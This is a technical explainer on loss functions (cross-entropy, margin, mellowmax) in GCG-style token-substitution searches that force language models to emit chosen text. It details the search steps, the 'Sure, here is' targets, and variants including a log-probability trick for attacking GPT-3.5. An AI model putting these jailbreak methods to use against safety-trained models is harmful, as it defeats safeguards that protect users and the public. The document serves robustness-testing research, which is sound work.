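# Cross-entropy, margin and mellowmax losses in token-substitution attacks on language models

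## How a token-substitution search works and where the loss enters

A token-substitution search automatically looks for a prompt that makes a language model produce a text chosen in advance. It starts from an arbitrary run of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), tries replacements one token at a time, and keeps the replacement that scores best. Researchers use these searches mainly to test robustness. If a search reliably gets a chat model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, that training has a gap. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and most later searches build on it.

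The same kind of search has other uses. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) present *TROPT*, a software framework for these searches, and list uses such as auditing models for memorised or toxic text, studying a model's internals, and recovering a prompt from the image it generated. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) applies GCG to prompt optimisation in general.

Every token-substitution search needs a loss, a number that measures how close a prompt comes to the goal, with lower values being better. GCG uses the cross-entropy loss. Some later searches use a margin or mellowmax loss instead, which is meant to help them find a working prompt sooner or more often. Whether it can help depends on how the search uses the loss.

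### Why testers force a fixed text

A tester wants to know whether the model will comply with a request, but a pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance. Almost every early prompt fails, and the result doesn't show which ones came close. Using a fixed target text gives each prompt a graded score from the first step. The search can also use the score's gradient to help choose which tokens to change.

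Choosing the target text takes judgement. Zou and colleagues decided against forcing a complete answer, since a request usually has many acceptable answers and a complete one would tie the prompt to a single request. They also considered forcing only the first word, such as "Sure", but the search might then find a prompt that cancels the request, for instance by asking for a joke instead, and the model would say "Sure" to that. They settled on an affirmative opening that repeats the request. For a harmless request, this might be "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". This relies on the model continuing in the same way after such an opening. A low loss does not show how often it does, so that has to be measured separately.

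### From logits to a loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{l_v}}{\sum_u e^{l_u}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest logit, which makes the output repeatable. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) used greedy decoding for their tests in *PAL*.

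To score a target text, the tester adds it after the prompt and reads the logits for each target token from a single run of the model, however long the target is. Each token's score depends on the prompt and the earlier target tokens, even if the model would have written something else. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. For example, if the target is "Bananas are blue" and each word is one token, the score for "blue" depends on the prompt plus "Bananas are", even if the model would have started its own response with "I".

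Multiplying the probabilities of the target tokens gives the probability of the whole target, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that product. For a prompt $x$ and target tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} -\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per target token. Some implementations divide the sum by $H$ to get a mean. This does not change how prompts rank, because the target's length is fixed during a search.

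Greedy decoding reproduces the target exactly if, under teacher forcing, the target token has a higher logit than every rival at every position. The model then picks the first target token, so the next position has the context that teacher forcing assumed, and the same holds at each later position. If a rival has a higher logit at any position, greedy decoding departs from the target there. An exact match therefore depends on the position where the target token's lead over its closest rival is smallest, while cross-entropy sums the loss over all positions.

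### One step of GCG

GCG changes only a suffix, a run of tokens after the user's request. Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix, and the search commonly starts from 20 exclamation marks. Putting the changeable tokens after the request is a convention. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG with them before the request and found that neither position was better on all five models they tested.

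With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token in a 20-token suffix. Ideally, each step would run the model on every resulting suffix and keep the one with the lowest loss. That takes far too much compute, so GCG first uses the gradient to choose a smaller set of candidates to test.

To do so it treats each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix to get the token's embedding, the list of numbers that it actually computes with. Every operation from there to the loss is smooth, so one backward pass yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of every one-hot vector. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write the entry for position $t$ and token $i$ as

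$$G_{t,i} = \langle g_t, W_E[i] \rangle$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the current embedding at position $t$ and $W_E[i]$ is the embedding of token $i$. The entry estimates how the loss would change if token $i$ stood at position $t$, and as *TAO-Attack* (2026) puts it, a more negative value indicates a stronger reduction. A single pass thus produces an estimate for all 640,000 neighbours. The estimates are linear, though, and a jump from one token to another is not a small movement, so they can be badly off.

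At each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which gives 5,120 possible replacements for a 20-token suffix. It then draws 512 candidates, each of which is the current suffix with one token replaced. For each candidate, it picks a position uniformly at random, then picks uniformly from the tokens shortlisted for that position. The search runs the model on every candidate to compute its true loss, a stage this comparison calls exact evaluation. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step begins by computing a new gradient.

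In GCG as published, the winning candidate replaces the current suffix even when its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Other users of the method prevent this. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which uses GCG defensively to find tokens that strengthen a safety instruction, accepts the winning candidate only if its loss is lower than the current one.

All of these parts had precedents before 2023. HotFlip (2018) used gradients to choose a token to flip, and AutoPrompt (2020) combined a gradient shortlist with exact evaluation. AutoPrompt commits to one position before it tests any replacements, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. With the same number of candidates per step, Zou and colleagues made Vicuna-7B output a target string word for word in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. Both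 searches used the cross-entropy loss, so the whole gap comes from the search procedure. This gap is a useful benchmark for the gains expected from a new loss.

A typical run lasts 500 steps. With 512 candidates per step, it makes 256,000 exact evaluations and 500 gradient computations, and the evaluations take nearly all the computing time. Li and colleagues timed a run of this size on Llama-2-7B at 49 minutes, and a run with 64 candidates per step at 7 minutes. Timings also depend on the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their own implementation of GCG with the popular public implementation nanoGCG, using identical settings on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Both reached about the same loss, but one took 60 minutes on average and the other 149. A claim that a loss makes the search faster means little unless it is based on evaluation counts or on timings from the same code.

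### Two uses of one loss

This procedure uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist candidate substitutions and the exact value of the loss to choose among them. The published algorithm takes a single loss as input and uses it for both steps, although they have different requirements. Shortlisting needs a loss with a usable derivative, while the final choice needs only a number for each candidate, which could come from a formula with no derivative.

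PAL, the attack that Sitawarin and colleagues built for models reachable only through a paid interface, uses different models to shortlist replacements and to choose the winner. An open model stands in for the hidden one, supplying the gradient for the shortlist and cutting 128 sampled candidates down to 32. The search then chooses among those 32 by the hidden model's loss, which uses a different formula. To save queries, it scores candidates only on as much of the target text as the best ones reproduce, and gives the rest an infinite loss. A simpler version drops the gradient and samples replacements at random, so the loss is used only to pick the winner. It still works, but less well. The algorithm would therefore allow a tester to make the shortlist with a margin loss and choose the winner by cross-entropy, or the reverse.

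Several faster variants of GCG recur in the evidence on losses, and they differ in which of these places they touch:

- GCG++, also from Sitawarin and colleagues, swaps in the margin loss, but at the same time adjusts the target text to the model's formatting habits and avoids testing the same suffix twice.
- Faster-GCG, as revised in 2026, keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes how candidates arise: it penalises replacement tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current one, samples the better-ranked ones more often, and skips suffixes that it has already tried.
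- MAC, which Zhang and Wei (2024) describe in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, makes the shortlist from a running average of past gradients and still picks the winner by its current exact loss.
- T-GCG, from Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, adds controlled randomness (simulated annealing) to both places, so that a candidate with a slightly worse loss sometimes wins.

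Ordinary GCG chooses among candidates using only the ranking of their losses. T-GCG bases each candidate's probability of being selected on how far its loss is above the lowest one, so the scale of the loss also matters.

The search can use almost any loss. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, ran GCG with no target text. The loss was the squared distance between the model's internal activations and a desired pattern, and the search found suffixes that made models answer in German. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used a squared error on the score from a reward model, a model that rates responses. Cross-entropy, margin and mellowmax losses are more alike, since all three start from the logits of a fixed target text.

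### Scoring a token and combining the tokens

A tester doesn't have to pick only one of cross-entropy, margin and mellowmax. People often describe them as rival "loss shapes", but that phrase covers two separate decisions.

One decision is how to score a single target token. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so the loss never reaches zero. The margin loss is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's logit, and it stops decreasing once the target leads by a set amount. Sitawarin and colleagues set this amount to zero, so a target token that already has the highest logit adds nothing to the loss.

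The other decision is how to combine the scores of all the target tokens into one number. The usual choice is the sum or the mean. Mellowmax is an alternative to the mean:

$$\text{mm}_\omega(s_1, \dots, s_H) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log \left( \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega s_i} \right)$$

Mellowmax is close to the mean of the scores $s_i$ when $\omega$ is close to zero, and as $\omega$ grows it approaches the largest score, which belongs to the worst-placed target token. The scores can be cross-entropies, margins or something else.

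A made-up example shows that the decisions are independent. The target is again "Bananas are blue", and for simplicity each target token has only one rival. With prompt A, "Bananas" and "are" each lead their rival by 3 logits, but "blue" trails by 1. With prompt B, all three target tokens lead by 0.5. Greedy decoding produces the target from prompt B but gets the last word wrong from prompt A. The table gives the loss of each prompt under the four possible combinations, with $\omega$ set to 1.

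| Score for each token | Combined by | Prompt A | Prompt B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mean | 0.470 | 0.474 | A |
| Margin | Mean | 0.33 | 0 | B |
| Cross-entropy | Mellowmax | 0.66 | 0.47 | B |
| Margin | Mellowmax | 0.45 | 0 | B |

Mean cross-entropy is slightly lower for the prompt that fails, because two very likely target tokens make up for the one that is less likely than a competing token. Changing how each token is scored reverses the order, and so does changing only how the scores are combined. This example is constructed to show the difference, and in a real search the losses will often rank the same prompt first. But anyone comparing "cross-entropy" with "mellowmax" should report which token score went into the mellowmax, since otherwise the experiment may have changed both the token score and the way scores are combined.

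## The case for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is still the default loss in token-substitution searches, although its mean can be lower for a prompt that fails than for one that works. The main argument for it is that it measures the probability of the target text. Its gradient also concentrates on the least likely target tokens, and a low enough loss guarantees that greedy decoding will produce the target.

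### What the loss measures

A tester who wants a model to produce a fixed text can search for the prompt that makes that text most probable. Early in the search, this probability is tiny. If each of 20 target tokens has a probability of 0.01, the whole target has a probability of $10^{-40}$. The gradient of the probability shrinks with it, and 16-bit arithmetic can round both to zero. The negative logarithm of the probability is 92.1, which is easy to work with, and minimising it selects the same prompt as maximising the probability.

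Reversing the logarithm turns a summed loss back into a probability:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x) = e^{-\mathcal{L}(x)}$$

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to report the probability of the exact target alongside the loss. If the system samples each token according to the model's probabilities, a summed loss of 5 means a 0.7% chance of the target, a loss of 1 means 37%, and a loss of 0.1 means 90%. A margin loss doesn't translate into a probability this way, because the target's lead over its strongest rival doesn't determine how much probability the other rivals share.

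*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) calls cross-entropy on the whole sequence a natural choice when the goal is to sample from the true distribution of text, but this reasoning doesn't carry over to greedy decoding. A deterministic decoder puts all its probability on one text, so the paper finds that its cross-entropy against any distribution with more than one possible text is infinite. With a single fixed target, the cross-entropy of greedy output would be zero for an exact match and infinite for anything else. This pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance, so searches compute the loss from the model's own probabilities, even when the tester will decode greedily. A prompt with a lower loss can therefore still do worse under greedy decoding.

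On average, the loss and the exact-match rate agree fairly well. Zou and colleagues reported both for GCG, AutoPrompt and two methods that optimise a continuous version of the prompt, GBDA and PEZ.

| Method | Loss, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches | Loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| PEZ | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.5 | 25% | 0.9 | 3% |
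| GCG | 0.1 | 88% | 0.3 | 57% |

The exact-match rate never falls as the loss falls, even across all eight results from the two models combined. This supports cross-entropy as a measure of progress. The comparison included no other loss, so it doesn't show that GCG would have found fewer matches with a different one.

### How the gradient divides its effort

For a single target token $y$, the loss in terms of the logits is

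$$-\log p(y) = -l_y + \log \sum_u e^{l_u}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit of any token $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial l_v}\bigl(-\log p(y)\bigr) = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the model's probabilities minus the one-hot vector of the target.

Suppose that after "Bananas are" the model gives "blue" (the target) a probability of 0.2, "yellow" 0.5, "green" 0.2 and all other tokens a total of 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is −0.8 for "blue", 0.5 for "yellow" and 0.2 for "green". Lowering the loss means raising the logit of "blue" and lowering the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, so "yellow" is pushed down two and a half times as hard as "green". Pushing "green" down is useful because "green" might otherwise become the most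 likely token once "yellow" falls.

To build the shortlist, the backward pass combines these values with the effect of each prompt token on each logit and sums the results over all target positions. The gradient on a target token's own logit has magnitude $1 - p(y)$, which is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, 0.3 at 0.7, and 0.01 at 0.99. The shortlist therefore tends to favour replacements that help the least likely target tokens, without any extra weighting.

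In support of the margin loss, Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers, where it did better because it avoids vanishing gradients in the softmax. By the formula above, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when an attack tries to make a classifier's confident answer less likely, because $1 - p(y)$ is then close to zero. A token-substitution search instead tries to make an unlikely target more likely. The gradient on the target's logit is largest when the target is least likely, and it vanishes only when the target is already almost certain. Sitawarin and colleagues also report that the margin loss worked better in their own tests, and the gradient argument doesn't refute that result.

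Cross-entropy is smooth everywhere, and in its plain form it has no settings to tune. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tried both cross-entropy and margin losses in Soft-GCG, a variant that optimises mixtures of tokens before choosing actual tokens. For the margin loss, they had to choose how far the target should lead, and chose 5 logits. They also gave the first target token five times the weight of the others, which is possible with any loss.

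Cross-entropy also keeps falling as a target token's lead grows, even after its logit is the highest. With a single competing token, the loss is 0.644 at a lead of 0.1 logits, 0.049 at 3 and 0.002 at 6, so widening a narrow lead lowers the loss much more than widening a large one. A wider lead gives the search some protection, because each replacement in the suffix can shift the logits at every target position, and a token with a tiny lead could easily lose it at the next step.

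However, further optimisation can make a suffix less effective on other models. When Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix against four models, its success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to decline, even though the loss on the four models was still falling slowly.

### The log 2 guarantee

If the summed loss is below $\log 2$ (about 0.693, using the natural logarithm), greedy decoding produces the whole target. The proof is short:

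1. Each target token adds $-\log p(y_i)$ to the sum, which is never negative. If the sum is below $\log 2$, then so is each term.
2. A term below $\log 2$ means that $p(y_i)$ is above one half.
3. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so all the rivals together have less than one half. The target token therefore has the highest logit.
4. With the target token ahead at every position under teacher forcing, greedy decoding reproduces the whole target.

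No higher threshold would work in every case. For example, if one target token has a probability of 0.49, its rival has 0.51, and the other target tokens are almost certain, the summed loss is about 0.71 and greedy decoding picks the rival.

The guarantee requires the loss summed over the target tokens to be below 0.693. For a 20-token target, that means a mean loss below 0.035, and a mean just below 0.693 guarantees nothing. The guarantee also applies only to the exact tokens that the search scored. Converting a suffix to text and back can produce different tokens, as *Claudini* (2026), a benchmark for these searches, notes of some suffixes it prints.

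Exact evaluation during a search already produces the logits, which show whether the target token ranks first at every position, so the search can detect success without the guarantee. The guarantee is more useful to someone who has only the loss, for example from a log file.

### Twenty tokens and one weak link

The main objection is that a good average can hide a failing token, as it did for prompt A in the "Bananas are blue" example. With a longer target, the gap can be much wider. Suppose the target has 20 tokens, and with one prompt each of them has a probability of 0.7. With a second prompt, 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01, while a rival token has 0.9.

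| Target tokens | Mean loss | Summed loss | Chance of the target when sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 0.7 | 0.357 | 7.13 | 0.08% | Produces the target |
| 19 at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 0.240 | 4.80 | 0.83% | Fails |

Cross-entropy is lower for the second prompt, which fails under greedy decoding. The first prompt works even though its summed loss is more than ten times $\log 2$, so the guarantee does not cover every prompt that succeeds. If the system samples its output, though, cross-entropy ranks the two prompts correctly, because the second is about ten times as likely to produce the target. The objection is therefore strongest for tests that use greedy decoding and count exact matches.

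Defenders of cross-entropy can reply that the search doesn't stop there. The weak token accounts for 96% of the second prompt's remaining loss and about 84% of the total gradient on the target logits. Doubling its probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would lower the summed loss by 0.69, while making the other 19 tokens certain would lower it by only 0.19. Almost any large further improvement therefore has to come from the weak token.

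That reply holds only if a suitable replacement exists and the search finds it before its budget runs out. A single replacement that improves the weak token may make several other tokens worse, and GCG tests only 512 candidates per step. The search could also move in the wrong direction, replacing a prompt like the first with one like the second because the second has a lower loss. Testers can guard against this by checking the logits at each step and saving any prompt that works. This needs no extra model runs, but it doesn't help if the search never finds a working prompt.

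A similar problem arises when one suffix has to work for many requests. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, argue that requests on which the suffix already succeeds still have a loss above zero, so they keep taking up effort that harder requests need. The defence of cross-entropy is weaker here, because the model may comply in words that differ from the target, and a request that already succeeds can then have one of the highest losses.

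Xiao and colleagues still used the mean cross-entropy to choose each token replacement. Instead of one 500-step run, they divided the 500 steps between ten short runs and continuations of the four most promising suffixes, then picked a winner. To choose among suffixes, they first favoured those that brought many requests below a loss threshold, then combined the mean loss with the average loss on the hardest requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, these changes raised GCG's judged success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. When they used the mean loss alone to pick the final suffix, the rate was 55.0%. The mean was evidently a poor way to pick the final suffix in this test, but the new score still consists entirely of cross-entropies. The result therefore counts against averaging over requests more than against cross-entropy as a score for each request.

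### Who keeps cross-entropy, and why

Researchers who use cross-entropy seldom argue for it. Cakar and colleagues defend it briefly, writing that it "directly aligns with the adversarial goal of maximizing target probability". This is true by definition when the goal is to make a fixed text likely, but less clearly true when the tester wants an exact match under greedy decoding, or wants the model to show some behaviour in any wording.

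*Claudini*, a March 2026 benchmark, gives a practical reason to use cross-entropy, which is that a common loss makes it possible to compare search procedures that began with different objectives. In the benchmark, AI agents write new search algorithms to compete with 33 earlier methods. Many of those methods had parts designed for a particular use, such as penalties for refusals, rewards from a judge model or extra weight on the first target token. The benchmark removes most of these parts and scores every method by its cross-entropy over the full target, under a fixed compute budget. Its general test uses targets of ten random tokens so that methods can't exploit the meaning of the text.

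However, the benchmark scores agents by cross-entropy, so it favors that loss in comparisons. A margin loss stops rewarding a target token once its lead is large enough, while the benchmark continues to give credit for a larger lead. The scoring also gave agents a direct incentive to keep cross-entropy. One agent tried using the margin loss for the gradient and cross-entropy to choose among candidates, but the best methods that the benchmark describes in detail use cross-entropy for both.

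There is a mathematical reason as well, which comes from critics of the fixed target. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, object that a likely target need not lead to the behaviour under test. In one case, GCG found a suffix that gave the affirmative opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, and the model still continued harmlessly. They propose maximising the expected reward $R(y)$ that a judge model gives to the model's responses $y$. Since the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

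$$\nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the negative gradient of the cross-entropy. In practice, the search estimates this sum from a few responses. It uses a weighted sum of their cross-entropies to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. With a single fixed target and a reward of 1, the method reduces to ordinary GCG. The new objective roughly doubled GCG's judged success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The improvement came from changing which texts the search aims for, and the search still scored each text with cross-entropy.

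Other searches also build on cross-entropy. According to *Claudini*, the original TAO-Attack starts with the cross-entropy of the target and subtracts a multiple of the cross-entropy of a refusal, to make the target more likely and the refusal less likely. DeGCG alternates between the cross-entropy of the first target token and that of the full target. Because each term is a log-probability, designers can combine scores for different texts, or parts of one text, on a common scale.

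## The case for the margin loss

The margin loss seems well suited to greedy decoding, which only needs each target token to rank first, because the loss stops falling once the target leads by a set amount. The researchers who introduced it to language models gave a different reason, vanishing softmax gradients. That argument comes from work on image classifiers and largely fails for prompts.

### From image classifiers to prompts

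Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. They minimised the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times an objective designed to reach zero or below when the classifier gives the chosen label. They compared seven objectives on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found the same ordering on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table shows the MNIST results for randomly chosen labels, with pixel values kept in range by the same method as in their final attack.

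| What the objective measures | Success | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between the top rival's probability and the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same gap, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from one half | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between the top rival's logit and the target's (margin loss) | 100% | 3.47 |
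| The same logit gap, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

The distortion figures cover only successful attacks, which makes objectives that often failed look better than they were. Cross-entropy never failed, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer. It needed about 25% more distortion than the margin loss in this setting, and between 18% and 34% more across all the settings they tried.

They attribute this to the constant $c$, which has to balance the two terms throughout the run. For the cross-entropy objective, they measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest successful one. A constant large enough to change the image at the start is therefore far too large later on, and the attack then does little to limit distortion. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a single constant suits the margin loss much better.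 This advantage doesn't apply to prompts, because GCG's suffix can be any 20 tokens, so its objective has no distortion term and needs no such constant.

In 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues applied the margin loss to prompts in GCG++, and Li and colleagues did the same in the first version of Faster-GCG, calling the change from cross-entropy a minor adjustment. The 2026 revision of Faster-GCG went back to cross-entropy. Both teams also tested the effect of the loss separately, and the results depended on the model and on what else they had changed.

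Li and colleagues add that the margin loss was used by the winning entry in the red-teaming track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where teams competed to draw unwanted behaviour out of a safety-trained model. This is hard to confirm. Li and colleagues cite the organisers' description of the competition, but the abstract in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) was written before anyone had won. The winners presented their work at the conference, but NeurIPS's *Description of winning methods* (2023) lists the talks without a written account. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe their own entry, which won a different track and used mellowmax.

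Even if the statement is correct, it is weak evidence for the margin loss. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), classifiers scored the red-teaming entries by whether each prompt brought out the behaviour, so a win reflects the whole entry, including its choice of target texts.

Cross-entropy is still used. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (October 2026) uses GCG to make models give an answer planted in a passage, and it minimises the mean cross-entropy.

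### The formula and its gradient

For a target token $y$ and a threshold $\kappa$, the margin loss is

$$\ell_\kappa(y) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \max_{v \neq y} l_v - l_y + \kappa\Bigr)$$

The inner maximum selects the rival token with the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner wrote the loss as the logit gap with a floor at $-\kappa$. Their version is lower by $\kappa$ everywhere, so it has the same gradient and ranks prompts in the same order.

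While the target's lead is smaller than $\kappa$, the gradient is −1 on the target's logit, +1 on the strongest rival's and 0 on all others. Once the lead exceeds $\kappa$, the gradient is zero. In the earlier example, the model gave "blue" (the target) a probability of 0.2 after "Bananas are", with "yellow" at 0.5 and "green" at 0.2. The margin loss gives gradients of −1 for "blue", +1 for "yellow" and 0 for "green", whereas cross-entropy gave −0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

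If the threshold $\kappa$ is positive and the loss is zero at every position, the target token always has the highest logit, so greedy decoding produces the whole target. With $\kappa = 0$, the same holds unless a rival ties with the target token, in which case the decoder might pick the rival.

With $\kappa = 0$, the converse also holds, so every prompt that works under greedy decoding has zero loss. Cross-entropy lacks this property. The earlier prompt, with 20 target tokens each at a probability of 0.7, works and has zero margin loss, but its summed cross-entropy is 7.13. A positive threshold removes part of this advantage, because a prompt can then work while its margin loss is still above zero.

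### How it relates to cross-entropy

With a single rival $r$, both losses depend only on the logit gap $m = l_r - l_y$, which is positive while the target is behind. Cross-entropy becomes

$$-\log p(y) = -\log \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_r}} = \log\left(1 + e^{m}\right)$$

This function is called softplus. The margin loss with a threshold of zero is $\max(0, m)$, known as the hinge. Softplus is a smooth version of the hinge, and the difference between them is $\log(1 + e^{-|m|})$, which peaks at $\log 2$ when the two tokens tie and shrinks quickly as $m$ moves away from zero.

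| Logit gap $m$ | Cross-entropy | Its slope | Margin loss | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (target far behind) | 5.007 | 0.993 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 (nearly won) | 0.744 | 0.525 | 0.1 | 1 |
| −1 (won) | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 (won easily) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

When the target token's logit is far below the highest logit, cross-entropy and the margin loss are almost the same. As the gap narrows, the slope of cross-entropy gradually decreases, while the margin loss keeps its full slope until the target has the highest logit, when the slope drops to zero. The last objective in Carlini and Wagner's comparison is the softplus of the logit gap, shifted by a constant, so they tested these two shapes directly. The softplus needed less than 2% more distortion than the hinge.

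Real vocabularies have thousands of rivals, and here the losses can differ more:

$$-\log p(y) = \log \sum_u e^{l_u} - l_y \qquad\qquad \ell_0(y) = \max_u l_u - l_y$$

The margin loss replaces the log-sum-exp of the logits in cross-entropy with the largest single logit. Cross-entropy is always at least as large as the margin loss, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 10.4 for Llama 2. Suppose 100 rivals each trail the target by 1 logit and all other tokens are negligible. Greedy decoding picks the target, so its margin loss is zero, but its probability is only 2.6% and its cross-entropy is 3.63. The margin loss is therefore a poor guide to success under sampling.

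The second formula also shows that the margin loss needs only the difference between two logits, which equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues relied on this to attack GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. When the target token was not among them, they repeated the query with a large constant added to its logit and corrected for the constant afterwards.

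### Do softmax gradients vanish?

The gradient of cross-entropy is strongest when the target is unlikely, so the vanishing gradients that Sitawarin and colleagues cite are not a problem in that case. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to beginning its response with "I" and 0.0001 to the target, "Bananas". Cross-entropy gives gradients of −0.9999 for "Bananas" and 0.999 for "I", while the margin loss gives −1 and 1, so the choice of loss makes almost no difference to the gradient at this position.

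The margin loss also has no advantage when the target token is already almost certain, because its gradient is zero once the token's lead passes the threshold.

The original vanishing gradients came from defensive distillation, a training method that made the logits about 100 times larger in the networks Carlini and Wagner were attacking. The probabilities of the wrong labels became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero, along with the gradients, and an older attack based on cross-entropy stalled. Using the margin loss fixed this, but so did dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax. Computing the log-probability directly from the logits also avoids the problem, because the gradient on the target's logit is still −1 even if the target's probability rounds to zero.

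*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends objectives based on logits, but for attacks that try to change a classifier's high-confidence prediction. A token-substitution search instead tries to raise the probability of target text that starts out unlikely.

Carlini and Wagner's results also give some support to cross-entropy. They attribute its poor performance to a gradient equal to the target's probability, which is tiny at the start. The negative log-probability that GCG minimises doesn't have such a gradient. Their fifth objective, which needed only 3% more distortion than the margin loss, looks much closer to GCG's loss. It is printed as $-\log(2p - 2)$, where $p$ is the target's probability, but this must be a mistake because $2p - 2$ is never positive. The intended formula is probably $-\log(2p)$, which falls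 to zero when $p$ reaches one half. If so, the objective is GCG's cross-entropy minus $\log 2$.

### Effort spent on tokens already won

A better argument for the margin loss is that it is zero for target tokens the model already ranks first, so the search can concentrate on the remaining ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the equivalent benefit for images. Once the classifier gives the chosen label, the margin loss is zero and the attack can concentrate on reducing the distortion.

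The margin loss helps most when many target tokens already rank first by narrow or moderate leads. Suppose 19 of 20 target tokens have a probability of 0.7 and the last one has 0.01. The first 19 already rank first, but under cross-entropy each still has a gradient of magnitude 0.3 on its own logit. Together they have 5.7, against 0.99 for the failing token, so about 85% of the total goes to tokens that already rank first. With a threshold of zero, the margin loss puts everything on the failing token. This makes less difference in the previous section's example, where the other 19 tokens had a probability of 0.99, because cross-entropy already gave the failing token about 84% of the total.

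The same reasoning applies to a suffix that has to work for many requests. With a threshold of zero, a request whose target text the model already produces adds nothing to the margin loss, so the search can focus on the others. This doesn't help with requests where the model complies in different words.

### Changing rivals and slipping leads

The gradient of the margin loss accounts for only the strongest rival, and a replacement can change which rival that is. In the "Bananas are" example, suppose a replacement lowers the logit of "yellow" by 1.5 and raises that of "green" by 1. The gradient of the margin loss leaves out "green" and predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5, but "green" becomes the strongest rival and the loss rises from 0.92 to 1. The gradient of cross-entropy includes "green" and predicts a fall of 0.55, while the actual fall is 0.05. Both gradients overestimate the improvement,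 by about 1.6 for the margin loss and 0.5 for cross-entropy.

Carlini and Wagner ran into a similar problem when they tried to limit the largest change to any pixel. They first penalised only the pixel with the largest change. The attack reduced that change while another pixel's change grew, then switched back, and made little progress. They fixed this by penalising every pixel whose change exceeded a limit. Cross-entropy similarly pushes down all the rivals at once.

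GCG is partly protected against changing rivals because it computes the true loss of each candidate before choosing one. In the example, the exact margin loss would show that the replacement had made "blue" trail by more, whereas cross-entropy would show a slight improvement. The margin loss is more useful here for greedy decoding. A poor shortlist still wastes evaluations on replacements that were never likely to help.

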